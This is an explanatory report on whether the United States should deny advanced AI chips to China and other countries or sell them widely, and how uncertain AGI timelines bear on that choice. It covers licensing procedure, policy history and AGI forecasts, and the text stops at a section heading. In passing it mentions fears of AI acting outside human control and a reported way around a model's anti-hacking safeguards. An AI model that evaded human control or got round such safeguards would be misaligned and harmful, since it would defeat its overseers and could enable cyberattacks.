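# AI chip denial or global diffusion when the date of AGI is unknown

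## What do chip denial and global diffusion mean?

American companies design most of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States government decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced ones. It can use that power in two broad ways. Under *denial*, the government refuses export licenses so that a country, above all China, gets as few advanced AI chips as possible. Under *diffusion*, American firms sell chips and AI systems widely abroad, and the United States gains market share and influence. People often say the wiser policy depends on the unknown arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level.

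### Chips and computing power

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper lines are the best-known examples, and Google and Amazon design their own. An AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training a model adjusts its weights through weeks of multiplication and addition, and running it requires more arithmetic with those weights for every answer. No single chip can do this fast enough for a leading model, so developers link thousands of chips in data centers. People in the field call the resulting computing power *compute*.

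The research group Epoch AI reports, in *What you need to know about AI chips*, that Nvidia's flagship chip cost $34,000 in 2022 and that a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. At that price, 100,000 chips cost $3.4 billion, not including the building or the electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas will cost $32 billion and will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4. Developers also need chips for research and for serving customers. In a country short of chips, developers therefore train fewer or smaller models, and companies and armed forces get less use out of the models they have.

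Few firms can supply these chips. Nearly all the chips pass through the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines for printing the circuits. The US government controls chipmaking equipment separately from chips, so it could loosen one set of rules while keeping the other. China's main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend line, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

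### How an export license works

The US restriction on selling AI chips to China, which news reports often call a "ban", is legally a license requirement with a stated policy on how officials will treat applications. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes this point in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, and whether a seller needs a license depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and the destination. The United States may allow an ally to buy what it withholds from an adversary, according to *Export Controls* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. American law also covers foreign-made goods that contain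 more than a minimal share of American content, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). This rule can apply to chips made in Taiwan.

A seller applies for a license by naming the item, the parties and the intended use. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets out the steps that follow. BIS examines the reliability of each party and any intelligence about them, and within nine days it can refer the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Each then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and BIS treats a department that doesn't answer as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can reach the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, not counting time spent on such things as background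 checks on the buyer or negotiations over the terms. BIS then approves the license, often with conditions, denies it, or returns the application without action. It may later revoke a license without notice.

Under a *presumption of denial*, officials are expected to refuse an export application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Some lawyers whom CRS cites describe this as "effectively barring" exports. Under *case-by-case review*, officials have no default answer and weigh each sale on its facts, but they can still refuse. Switching from the first standard to the second therefore doesn't guarantee that any chips will be exported, and a government could continue a policy of denial by rejecting one application after another.

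Sorting good sales from bad ones takes far more work from licensing staff than refusing nearly everything. When BIS moved one class of chips bound for China to case-by-case review, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not presumed. Staff must judge each of those applications on its merits. GAO found that the part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its workload grew considerably over that period.

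### China and everyone else

The debate over denial and diffusion conflates whether to sell advanced chips to China with how freely to sell them to *third countries*. Third countries are buyers other than the United States, its closest allies and China, such as the Gulf states, India or Malaysia. "Diffusion" can mean open sales to third countries but not to China, or open sales to everyone, and an argument for one may not support the other. Selling to a Chinese AI company gives a rival compute directly. With a data center in Abu Dhabi, the worry is that the chips or the models on them might leak, or that the host might misuse them.

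Someone can consistently oppose selling AI chips to China and support selling them to third countries. BIS (2026) took roughly this position in November 2026, when it declared the government committed to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes, while announcing a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from renting that technology through data centers elsewhere. The two policies may support each other, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia want more of Huawei's chips, which leaves Huawei fewer to offer the Gulf.

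The opposite pairing is less common but not absurd. An official might think that China will obtain adequate chips whatever Washington does, so American firms may as well earn the revenue on older models. The same official might still refuse to place the newest chips in third countries with weak security. American rules have partly followed this pattern. Under the January 2026 revision, BIS would consider on its merits an application to send Nvidia's H200 chip to a Chinese company in China, but it kept the presumption of denial for the same company's operations in other countries.

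As that example suggests, the chips' destination is not enough to distinguish a Chinese sale from a third-country one. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licenses for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. But it is easier to check who owns the buyer than how the chips are used. A Malaysian firm can buy chips legitimately and then resell them, or keep them and rent the computing power to a customer in Shenzhen. The more freely Washington allows sales to third countries, the more its China policy depends on knowing who ultimately uses the chips.

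The US government has changed its policy on both questions several times. The first broad controls on AI chips date from October 7, 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the scheme, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the licensing change followed in January 2026. In November 2026 BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) tightened controls on third countries and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

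### Control, diffusion and leverage

A December 2024 article from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sorts views on AI exports to countries other than China into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. It draws on dozens of interviews with companies, researchers and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. Carnegie calls the groupings crude, and some people mix them, for example by backing controls on chips but opposing controls on software.

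Suppose an American cloud company wants to build a large data center in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and fill it with current Nvidia chips. Supporters of *control* would refuse the export license. They want to keep the most advanced chips and models only in the United States, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and allies such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. This view is strongest among national security officials and analysts who expect AI to become much more powerful within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for it in a 2024 memo. Supporters argue that a host government with physical access to the building could steal the weights of the models inside, and that Chinese spies would find the Gulf an easier place to work than Virginia. They also argue that if a decisive breakthrough looked close, the host might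 seize the whole site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

The theft argument has some precedent, since Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information. Seizure is more speculative. Carnegie conceded in 2024 that it might sound far-fetched, and the parallel with Suez holds only if AI data centers become as strategically valuable as the canal was. Some people would also refuse the chips out of concern for AI safety, the effort to prevent catastrophes such as AI systems acting outside human control. They fear that each additional country with frontier computing power adds a competitor to a race, and that racing developers test less. Refusal works only if the UAE cannot get comparable chips elsewhere. Carnegie judged that China could not yet make enough for its own needs, let alone for export, but warned that this might change.

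Supporters of *diffusion* would approve the same data center quickly and attach few conditions. They include much of American business, among them chipmakers, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as analysts who expect AI to spread through economies over decades. Commercial interest explains part of their support, as Carnegie observes, but they also have a strategic argument. Customers who build their systems on one company's cloud find it expensive to leave, so the first provider may keep them. If the United States refuses, a Chinese company might offer the UAE a local data center for running models, which can require fewer cutting-edge chips than training them. Saudi Arabia, facing American restrictions on chips, expanded its joint ventures with Chinese firms and put $400 million into Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. This is consistent with the argument, although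 the Saudis might have made the investment anyway. Few supporters of diffusion want no rules at all. Some accept limited controls on hardware, but almost all oppose controls on software.

A third group would use the license to bargain, which Carnegie calls a strategy of *leverage*. Its members disagree about what to ask for. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would limit the demands to AI. For example, the UAE might have to guard model weights against theft, report AI incidents, check who rents the computing power and keep a register of its chips to get its data center. More traditional foreign policy officials would ask for wider concessions, such as a break with Huawei, an end to joint military exercises with China, or support for an American diplomatic initiative.

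Something close to this bargain has already taken place. The Biden administration approved a partnership between Microsoft and G42, the UAE's leading technology company, after G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. The deal also reportedly included security protocols. But Microsoft complained repeatedly about how long the chip licenses took, and Emirati sources told Carnegie that Chinese officials cited the delays as proof that the Americans were unreliable. Besides moving slowly, a government may misjudge how much to ask for, and either give away a strategic technology for minor favors or demand so much that it loses the customer to China.

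Leverage is one example of a *hedged policy*, meaning any policy between full denial and full diffusion. Governments can also hedge without bargaining, by limiting the quality or number of chips a country may buy, or by letting foreign customers rent computing power that remains under American control.

### Whose interests count

In this report, a "better" policy is one that does more for the security and influence of the United States. Export revenue counts mainly where it helps sustain them. Nearly everyone in this debate uses the same standard. It is also part of the mission of BIS, which GAO describes as advancing American national security, foreign policy and economic objectives and promoting continued American leadership in strategic technology. Aschenbrenner and the chipmakers largely agree that the United States should stay ahead, but they disagree about what will keep it there.

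Other governments might judge the outcomes differently. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to depend less on both Washington and Beijing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns such countries against relying for their security on AI systems they do not control. Someone mainly worried about AI accidents might care less about who leads than about how many developers are racing and how carefully they test, and would consider an American lead gained by testing less carefully a bad result.

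## Why would the date of AGI decide whether to sell chips?

Data centers replace AI chips every few years, but a country that has learned to make such chips may go on making them for decades. The usual argument for letting the date of AGI decide export policy starts from this difference. It is mainly an argument about sales to China, and it has two halves. If AGI is near, it runs:

1. AGI will arrive within a few years.
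2. The country that builds it first, even by a year or two, will gain an advantage that rivals cannot easily reverse.
3. How soon a country builds AGI, and how much it can then do with it, depends on how many advanced chips it has.
4. China cannot make enough of these chips in that time, so chips bought from American firms now would help it get there.

The United States should therefore refuse to sell. If AGI is far off, the argument runs the other way:

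5. AGI will not arrive for ten years or more.
6. By then, chips sold today will be obsolete.
7. What will count is which country has the stronger chip industry, and the customers to sustain it.
8. Denial costs American firms sales and pushes China to build an industry of its own.

The date of AGI does not by itself decide whether the United States should sell AI chips to China. Expecting AGI in 2028 supports refusing to sell only if a short lead is worth a great deal, and expecting it in 2045 supports selling only if refusal strengthens Chinese chipmakers.

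*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a 2025 brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, sets out both sides of the argument without choosing between them and calls the timeline the most crucial factor in policy. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom the brief quotes, expects the restrictions to lead to China winning in the long term unless AI "does something in the short-term". The Carnegie Endowment finds the same division in the debate over third countries. Supporters of control think it may be worth delaying a rival even briefly, while supporters of diffusion sometimes expect AI to be more like electricity than the atomic bomb.

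### How much is a short lead worth?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made the bluntest case for denying chips if AGI is near. In its 2025 comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, it estimated that powerful AI might emerge by 2027 and predicted that the first nation to develop it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". In *2028* (2026), Anthropic expected "transformative AI" by 2028, which it pictures as a country of geniuses in a data center. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, cutting off Chinese companies' access to data centers abroad, and preventing Chinese labs from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. With that lead, China would not match a breakthrough American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Without such measures, Anthropic warns, Chinese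 labs could trail by only a few months.

Anthropic competes with those labs and would gain from the policies it recommends. Its claim has also become more modest. The 2026 paper describes a continuing contest for advantage and warns against picturing a race with a finish line. If there is no finish line, a one-year lead is valuable only for what the leader can do with it.

A lead in AI would matter most if AI took over AI research, because strong models would then help build stronger ones and a small gap would widen. In January 2025, Programmable Mutter, a newsletter on politics and technology, described the Biden administration's worldwide chip plan as resting partly on a "bet on AGI" of this kind. It argued that if AGI does not come by 2027, any American lead will probably matter less and fade sooner.

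*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) doubts that leads in AI last long, because competitors soon reach rough parity. The record so far fits this. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least "several months" ahead of China's, although it blames smuggling and distillation for the gap being so small. But the argument is about a lead in AI that can do most of its own development. No country has had such a lead yet, so the record is weak evidence about what one would be worth.

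China may not be trying to reach AGI first. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, point out that Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 after Washington approved limited sales, although the chip is better than the domestic ones available to them. They argue that a country racing to build AGI would not turn down the better chip. But a country might turn it down if it expected AGI to be far off and the contest to be long, and wanted its own chipmakers to have the customers.

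### Selling because superintelligence is not imminent

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called the decision to license the H200 "nuts". In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman wrote that much of chip policy depends on whether AI progress will accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for a long time. A month later, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) considered the same question and argued against strict controls. It argues that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent and only American chips could reach it, because a delay of a few years would have given American firms a permanent advantage. If superintelligence isn't imminent, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the top end of the world's biggest chip market and leave it to Chinese chips that keep improving.

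That reasoning is conditional, so it could be sound however fast AI is progressing. But Brookings also claimed that the condition holds. In February 2026 it judged that scaling, or improving models by training them with more data and computing power, seemed to have "hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs.

This premise proved false within two months. In April Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them together. Anthropic says the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By June the US government considered the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newer models serious enough to restrict who could use them.

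Someone who favored looser controls because AI had stalled therefore no longer has that reason. The conditional still holds, because progress can be fast and still have far to go. Brookings's argument also depends on when superintelligence arrives, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all cognitive tasks. AGI could arrive well before that.

Brookings' second reason for loosening controls doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Chinese firms have built highly capable models despite the controls, and Zhipu built its GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. If denial cannot hold China back, it fails whether AGI is near or far. Anthropic replies that Chinese labs have kept up largely through smuggled chips, rented data centers in Southeast Asia and distillation, which would make denial incomplete but not useless.

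The case for selling chips if AGI is far off has another gap. Chips sold in 2026 will be obsolete by 2036, but chips sold in 2034 will not. The argument therefore supports selling now, and a government that followed it would have to recognize that AGI was approaching early enough to stop selling. The revenue and trained models that chips produce also outlast them. Anthropic stresses that labs with more computing power can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, which remain useful on the next generation of chips.

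### Do controls come too late, or matter too little?

The date may hardly matter, because export controls would fail whether AGI comes soon or much later. If it comes in two years, the factories and power plants that will supply it already exist or are under construction, and no new policy can move them. If AI instead adds a few percentage points a year to economic growth, the gains will go to whoever uses it most. Chips will end up wherever they earn the most, and Chinese firms can rent the chips they cannot buy. An export ban would then work like a tax, raising the price of computing power in China without keeping it out.

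This objection works better against subsidies for chip factories than against export controls. A factory takes years to build, whereas blocking a shipment of finished chips can leave a Chinese lab short of computing power within a year or so. The objection also ignores intermediate dates. If AGI is five to eight years away, controls have time to work, and China may not have time to catch up in chipmaking. Renting computing power is a poor substitute for owning chips, because Washington could probably make the large cloud companies cut off Chinese customers. When chip policy specialists raised such points, one proponent of the objection conceded that export controls would probably matter and that chips are less interchangeable than the objection assumes, but still found the overall case unclear.

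CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* implies that denying China chips does least if AGI is very near and more if it takes until the next decade, which nearly reverses the usual link between date and policy. Around the start of 2025, CSIS projected that the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China by the end of that year, but doubted that this would be decisive, because China needs only one lab that can match the best American one. By pooling smuggled chips, the weaker chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and Huawei's own, China could already assemble a cluster of about 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American clusters of the time, and possibly keep pace as those grew to several hundred thousand. But if a single leading model needs millions of chips by 2030, China could no longer gather enough.

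The reversal depends on training runs continuing to grow and China's factories not keeping pace. It also applies only to the chips needed to train one model. Patel argues, in the passage ICLE quotes, that a trained model does almost nothing by itself and that the economic and military effects come from running it on a huge scale. A country's total stock of chips matters a great deal for that, so denial could hurt China even if AGI came soon and a Chinese lab built it first.

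### AI that already matters

The case for denying China advanced chips may not depend on AGI. The US introduced its October 2022 controls a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and talk of superintelligence took off. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, the historian Chris Miller explains that officials had been watching models improve with larger training runs. If the trend held, a country would need the most advanced chips both to develop AI and to use it widely. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces are already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support hacking.

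On June 12, 2026, BIS required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The government's stated reason was a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking, not AGI. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model rather than to chips. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone. On June 26 the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for the more specialized model. On July 1 foreign users regained access to the more widely used one, with tighter safeguards.

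Present dangers support a weaker case for denial than imminent AGI does. An army may be able to run an existing model on far fewer chips than a lab needs to train the next one, and China makes some chips itself, so withholding American chips would limit military use without preventing it. The same models help defenders, as the Firefox repairs show. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes that Mythos found many of the browser maker's systems already fairly well protected. Ding sees some validity, though, in Anthropic's warning that Beijing would have had first access to such a model if a Chinese lab had built it first. His reason is that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might oblige a lab to share what it finds.

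So the United States has a reason to deny China chips no matter when AGI arrives. But denial would make China a somewhat less capable adversary without giving the United States a permanent lead, and Washington has to weigh that benefit against the revenue and influence that sales would bring.

### Withholding the machines that make chips

If AGI is distant and what counts in 2040 is the strength of China's chip industry, the United States has more reason to withhold the machines that industry depends on. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, observes in *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) that even smuggled chips need replacing after a few years, whereas limits on chipmaking equipment restrict what China can produce for years to come. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the same distinction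 from a very different starting point. Its draft treaty would presume approval for chip sales within member states but not for sales of chipmaking equipment, in case a country joined, built up its own supply chain and then withdrew.

Several people who doubt other export controls accept those on chipmaking equipment. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whom Carnegie had quoted in 2024 as a supporter of diffusion, told Congress in November 2025 that the United States had withheld advanced chips from China but not "the machines that make the machines". He said these gaps had meaningfully helped China's rapid progress in chipmaking. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom ICLE cites on the case where AGI is far off, would drop the controls on finished chips and tighten those on equipment. The two measures might reinforce each other, since Chinese chipmakers would have worse tools and would have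 to compete with Nvidia for customers in China.

Equipment controls could also drive China to build its own machines. CNAS answers that sales already help China do so, because Chinese engineers learn from the foreign firms that install and service the equipment. Persuading allies to adopt the controls is harder. ICLE reports that China accounted for 29% of the Dutch company ASML's sales in 2023, and Japanese and German firms also supply parts of the process that China cannot easily replace. The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of critical tools for advanced Chinese factories. Allies would have 150 days to make sufficient progress toward matching the rules before Washington imposed its own restrictions on their companies.

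CNAS supports the bill but warns that allies resent giving up Chinese revenue while American firms sell AI chips to China. This is a problem for Thompson's combination, because the more freely Washington sells chips to China, the harder it becomes to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to withhold the machines.

### Does adoption matter more than being first?

Ding's own research challenges the assumption that it matters much who builds AGI first. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024), Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy, benefits the country that adopts it fastest and most widely, wherever it was invented. The standard explanation of how technological revolutions shift power between countries instead credits those that monopolize innovation in important new industries. *Engines of Power* (2021), which Ding wrote with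 Allan Dafoe, applies similar reasoning to electricity's effect on armed forces. Electrification changed militaries over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

If AI follows this pattern, a country gains little from inventing AGI first unless its businesses and armed forces learn to use it. Guarding the technology may even backfire. Carnegie cites Britain's attempts to stop exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which mainly shrank the market for British firms and eventually gave other countries a competitive edge.

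This seems to weaken the case for denial at any date, but Ding's conclusion about chips still depends on timing. Ding writes in ChinAI that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the benefits of controls shrink and their drawbacks matter more, including a more independent Chinese chip industry and supply chains outside Washington's control. This is the standard argument, except that the date that matters is when AGI changes what economies and armies can do, which may be long after a lab builds it. If AGI arrived in 2028 but had its main effects in 2045, the right chip policy would be the one suited to 2045.

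Anthropic expects almost no such delay and says a government could deploy a newly capable model "in weeks, not years". Ding replies that the company's evidence is a discussion of weapons development in the Ukraine war, and that people have overhyped the use of AI in drones.

AGI might still spread faster than electricity did, because it could do much of the adaptation work itself, such as rewriting old software or training staff. Ding responds with an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganize their jobs around directing and monitoring it. The experiment shows that adaptation takes effort, but it is much weaker evidence that adaptation will take decades, especially if later models can do the cleanup.

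Adoption also requires chips. The Asia Society reported in 2026 that demand had overwhelmed Zhipu's servers and forced it to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their previous daily level. If wide adoption decides which country gains power, denying China chips hinders the adoption it needs. Ding might answer that chips are not the main obstacle, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate despite strong domestic providers. If institutions and habits hold China back, withholding chips would add little.

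Ding's theory is therefore a clearer argument against refusing chips to third countries than against refusing them to China. An Indian or Emirati company that builds on American systems adds to American influence. The Asia Society warns that selling chips to China could reduce that influence by letting Chinese companies serve more customers abroad, in competition with the American systems that Washington wants to export.

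### What the date still decides

The case for denying chips to China is stronger if AGI will arrive soon. How much stronger depends on whether AGI would widen a small lead and change national power shortly after it arrives. Some people who expect AGI soon would rather seek a pause or cooperation with China, which denying it chips might make harder.

If AGI is far off, the chips sold to China this year are less dangerous. But any lasting benefit from selling them depends on whether American sales keep customers loyal and slow China's own chip industry. A distant date is also no reason to sell China chipmaking equipment, because the longer the contest lasts, the more a country gains from being able to make its own chips, and the more the United States would give up by selling China the tools.

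Knowing the date of AGI would help least in deciding whether to sell chips to third countries. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, and both want to keep advanced chips from China. But Aschenbrenner would keep the most important data centers out of the Gulf, while Anthropic wants Washington to promote American AI around the world so that Chinese companies cannot establish themselves first. An official choosing between these policies would need to know how well a host country can protect a data center and how likely it is to turn to Huawei if refused, which can't be learned from a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

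## How likely is AGI soon, and how likely much later?

AGI forecasts current at the end of 2026 range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and also define AGI differently, so each date should be given with its definition.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists, along with "superforecasters", people with strong records on short-term questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the panel's latest AGI dates. The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, models AI progress mathematically, then adjusts the results by judgment. Its newest forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The other figures in the table come from *Artificial General Intelligence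 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND. Language models drafted most of that review, and RAND's researchers checked it.

| Forecasters and method | Date | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, AI experts (poll) | April–May 2026 | AI on sale that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
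| Same panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues (models and judgment) | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Metaculus users (pooled online predictions) | Early 2026 | AI that meets the website's own test, a lower bar than most definitions | 50% by about 2033 |
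| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (public statement) | January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields | One to two years |
| AI researchers (survey) | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Same survey | 2023 | Full automation of labor | 50% by 2116 |

The panel's experts gave an 80% chance that AGI will come this century. Their dates assume that it does, so the probabilities attached to those dates must be multiplied by 80%, which gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Spreading the 20% evenly over the years to 2039 gives about 6% by the end of 2030. This calculation is crude because its inputs are medians of many people's answers. The panel also had to judge when most of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after a company first built it.

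Even so, definitions cannot explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. The project sets a higher standard of skill than the panel, AI that surpasses the best human experts, yet gives it about even odds by the end of 2027.

The laboratories have also made statements about automating AI research, which could come before AGI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and companies that raise money on the promise of powerful AI have reason to name early dates. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026). He also urged AI companies to agree on a ceiling for development, which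 is harder to explain as salesmanship.

### Why the shortest forecasts got shorter

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. By November all the project's forecasters thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

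The biggest reason was an inspection of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

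Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that reached it by then. In those, the median arrival date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

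The model assigned a 4% probability to what then happened, so it may have faults that discarding simulations does not fix. The forecasters have not settled on what went wrong. Their update is a serious warning, but much of it depends on one redacted inspection of one company.

The panel's forecast has the opposite weakness. Its members answered six months before METR's report. They also expected AI to complete tasks up to about 3.4 hours long with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR credited Anthropic's Mythos Preview with 3 hours and 6 minutes before the poll closed.

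### Why a trend in task length is not a date for AGI

That length is a version of METR's *time horizon*, perhaps the most closely watched measure of AI progress. METR gives models tasks, largely in software, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's standard time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

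At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold each year. If the trend continued, models would handle tasks of about 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) in late 2027 and 2,700 hours (more than a working year) a year later.

Turning this into a date for AGI requires deciding how long a horizon is long enough. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. But forecasting from the trend requires picking a finite horizon. In April, Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, largely because a new model was impressive (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*; Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

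The measurements are less of a problem. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data and found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, that would move a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. But the best models passed the easier range some time ago, so it cannot explain their recent gains.

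A more serious problem is that the trend comes mainly from tasks a computer can check. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program either passes its tests or fails them. They have no such test for whether a research direction is promising. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

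Real work is messier than a test in other ways. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models. This suggests a horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's own research, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the companies' internal records with horizons estimated from a general index of AI ability. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam considers the objections that the index may be a poor guide to horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the recorded tasks may have been impossible.

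These weaknesses are the best current reason to expect AGI much later. If judgment does not improve along with coding, AI could do year-long programming projects and still be unable to run a company or a ministry. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, go further and argue that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, so AGI will need a different approach. But AI that can code and run experiments might help find that approach. The two sides would mainly need to settle whether AI research itself requires the judgment that AI lacks.

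### What a median leaves out

Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median date for AGI. One thinks current methods will either succeed soon or stall until somebody invents better ones, so they give a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 but only 20% for the following decade. The other expects steady progress with no shortcuts and gives 3% by the end of 2029.

A chip sold to China in 2027 will probably still be running in 2029. The first forecaster puts the chance that AGI arrives while the chip is in use at nearly one in three, and the second puts it at about one in thirty. An official told only "2040" by both would miss this tenfold difference in the danger of the sale.

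The AI Futures Project's August forecasts for the automated coder differ in the opposite way. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave it a 10% chance by January 2027. But Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance by April 2030, while Halstead's forecast reached 90% only in January 2050 and Lifland's only in October 2070. An official worried about the coming months could treat Kokotajlo's and Halstead's forecasts alike, but one planning for the 2030s could not.

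### Why RAND distrusts exact dates

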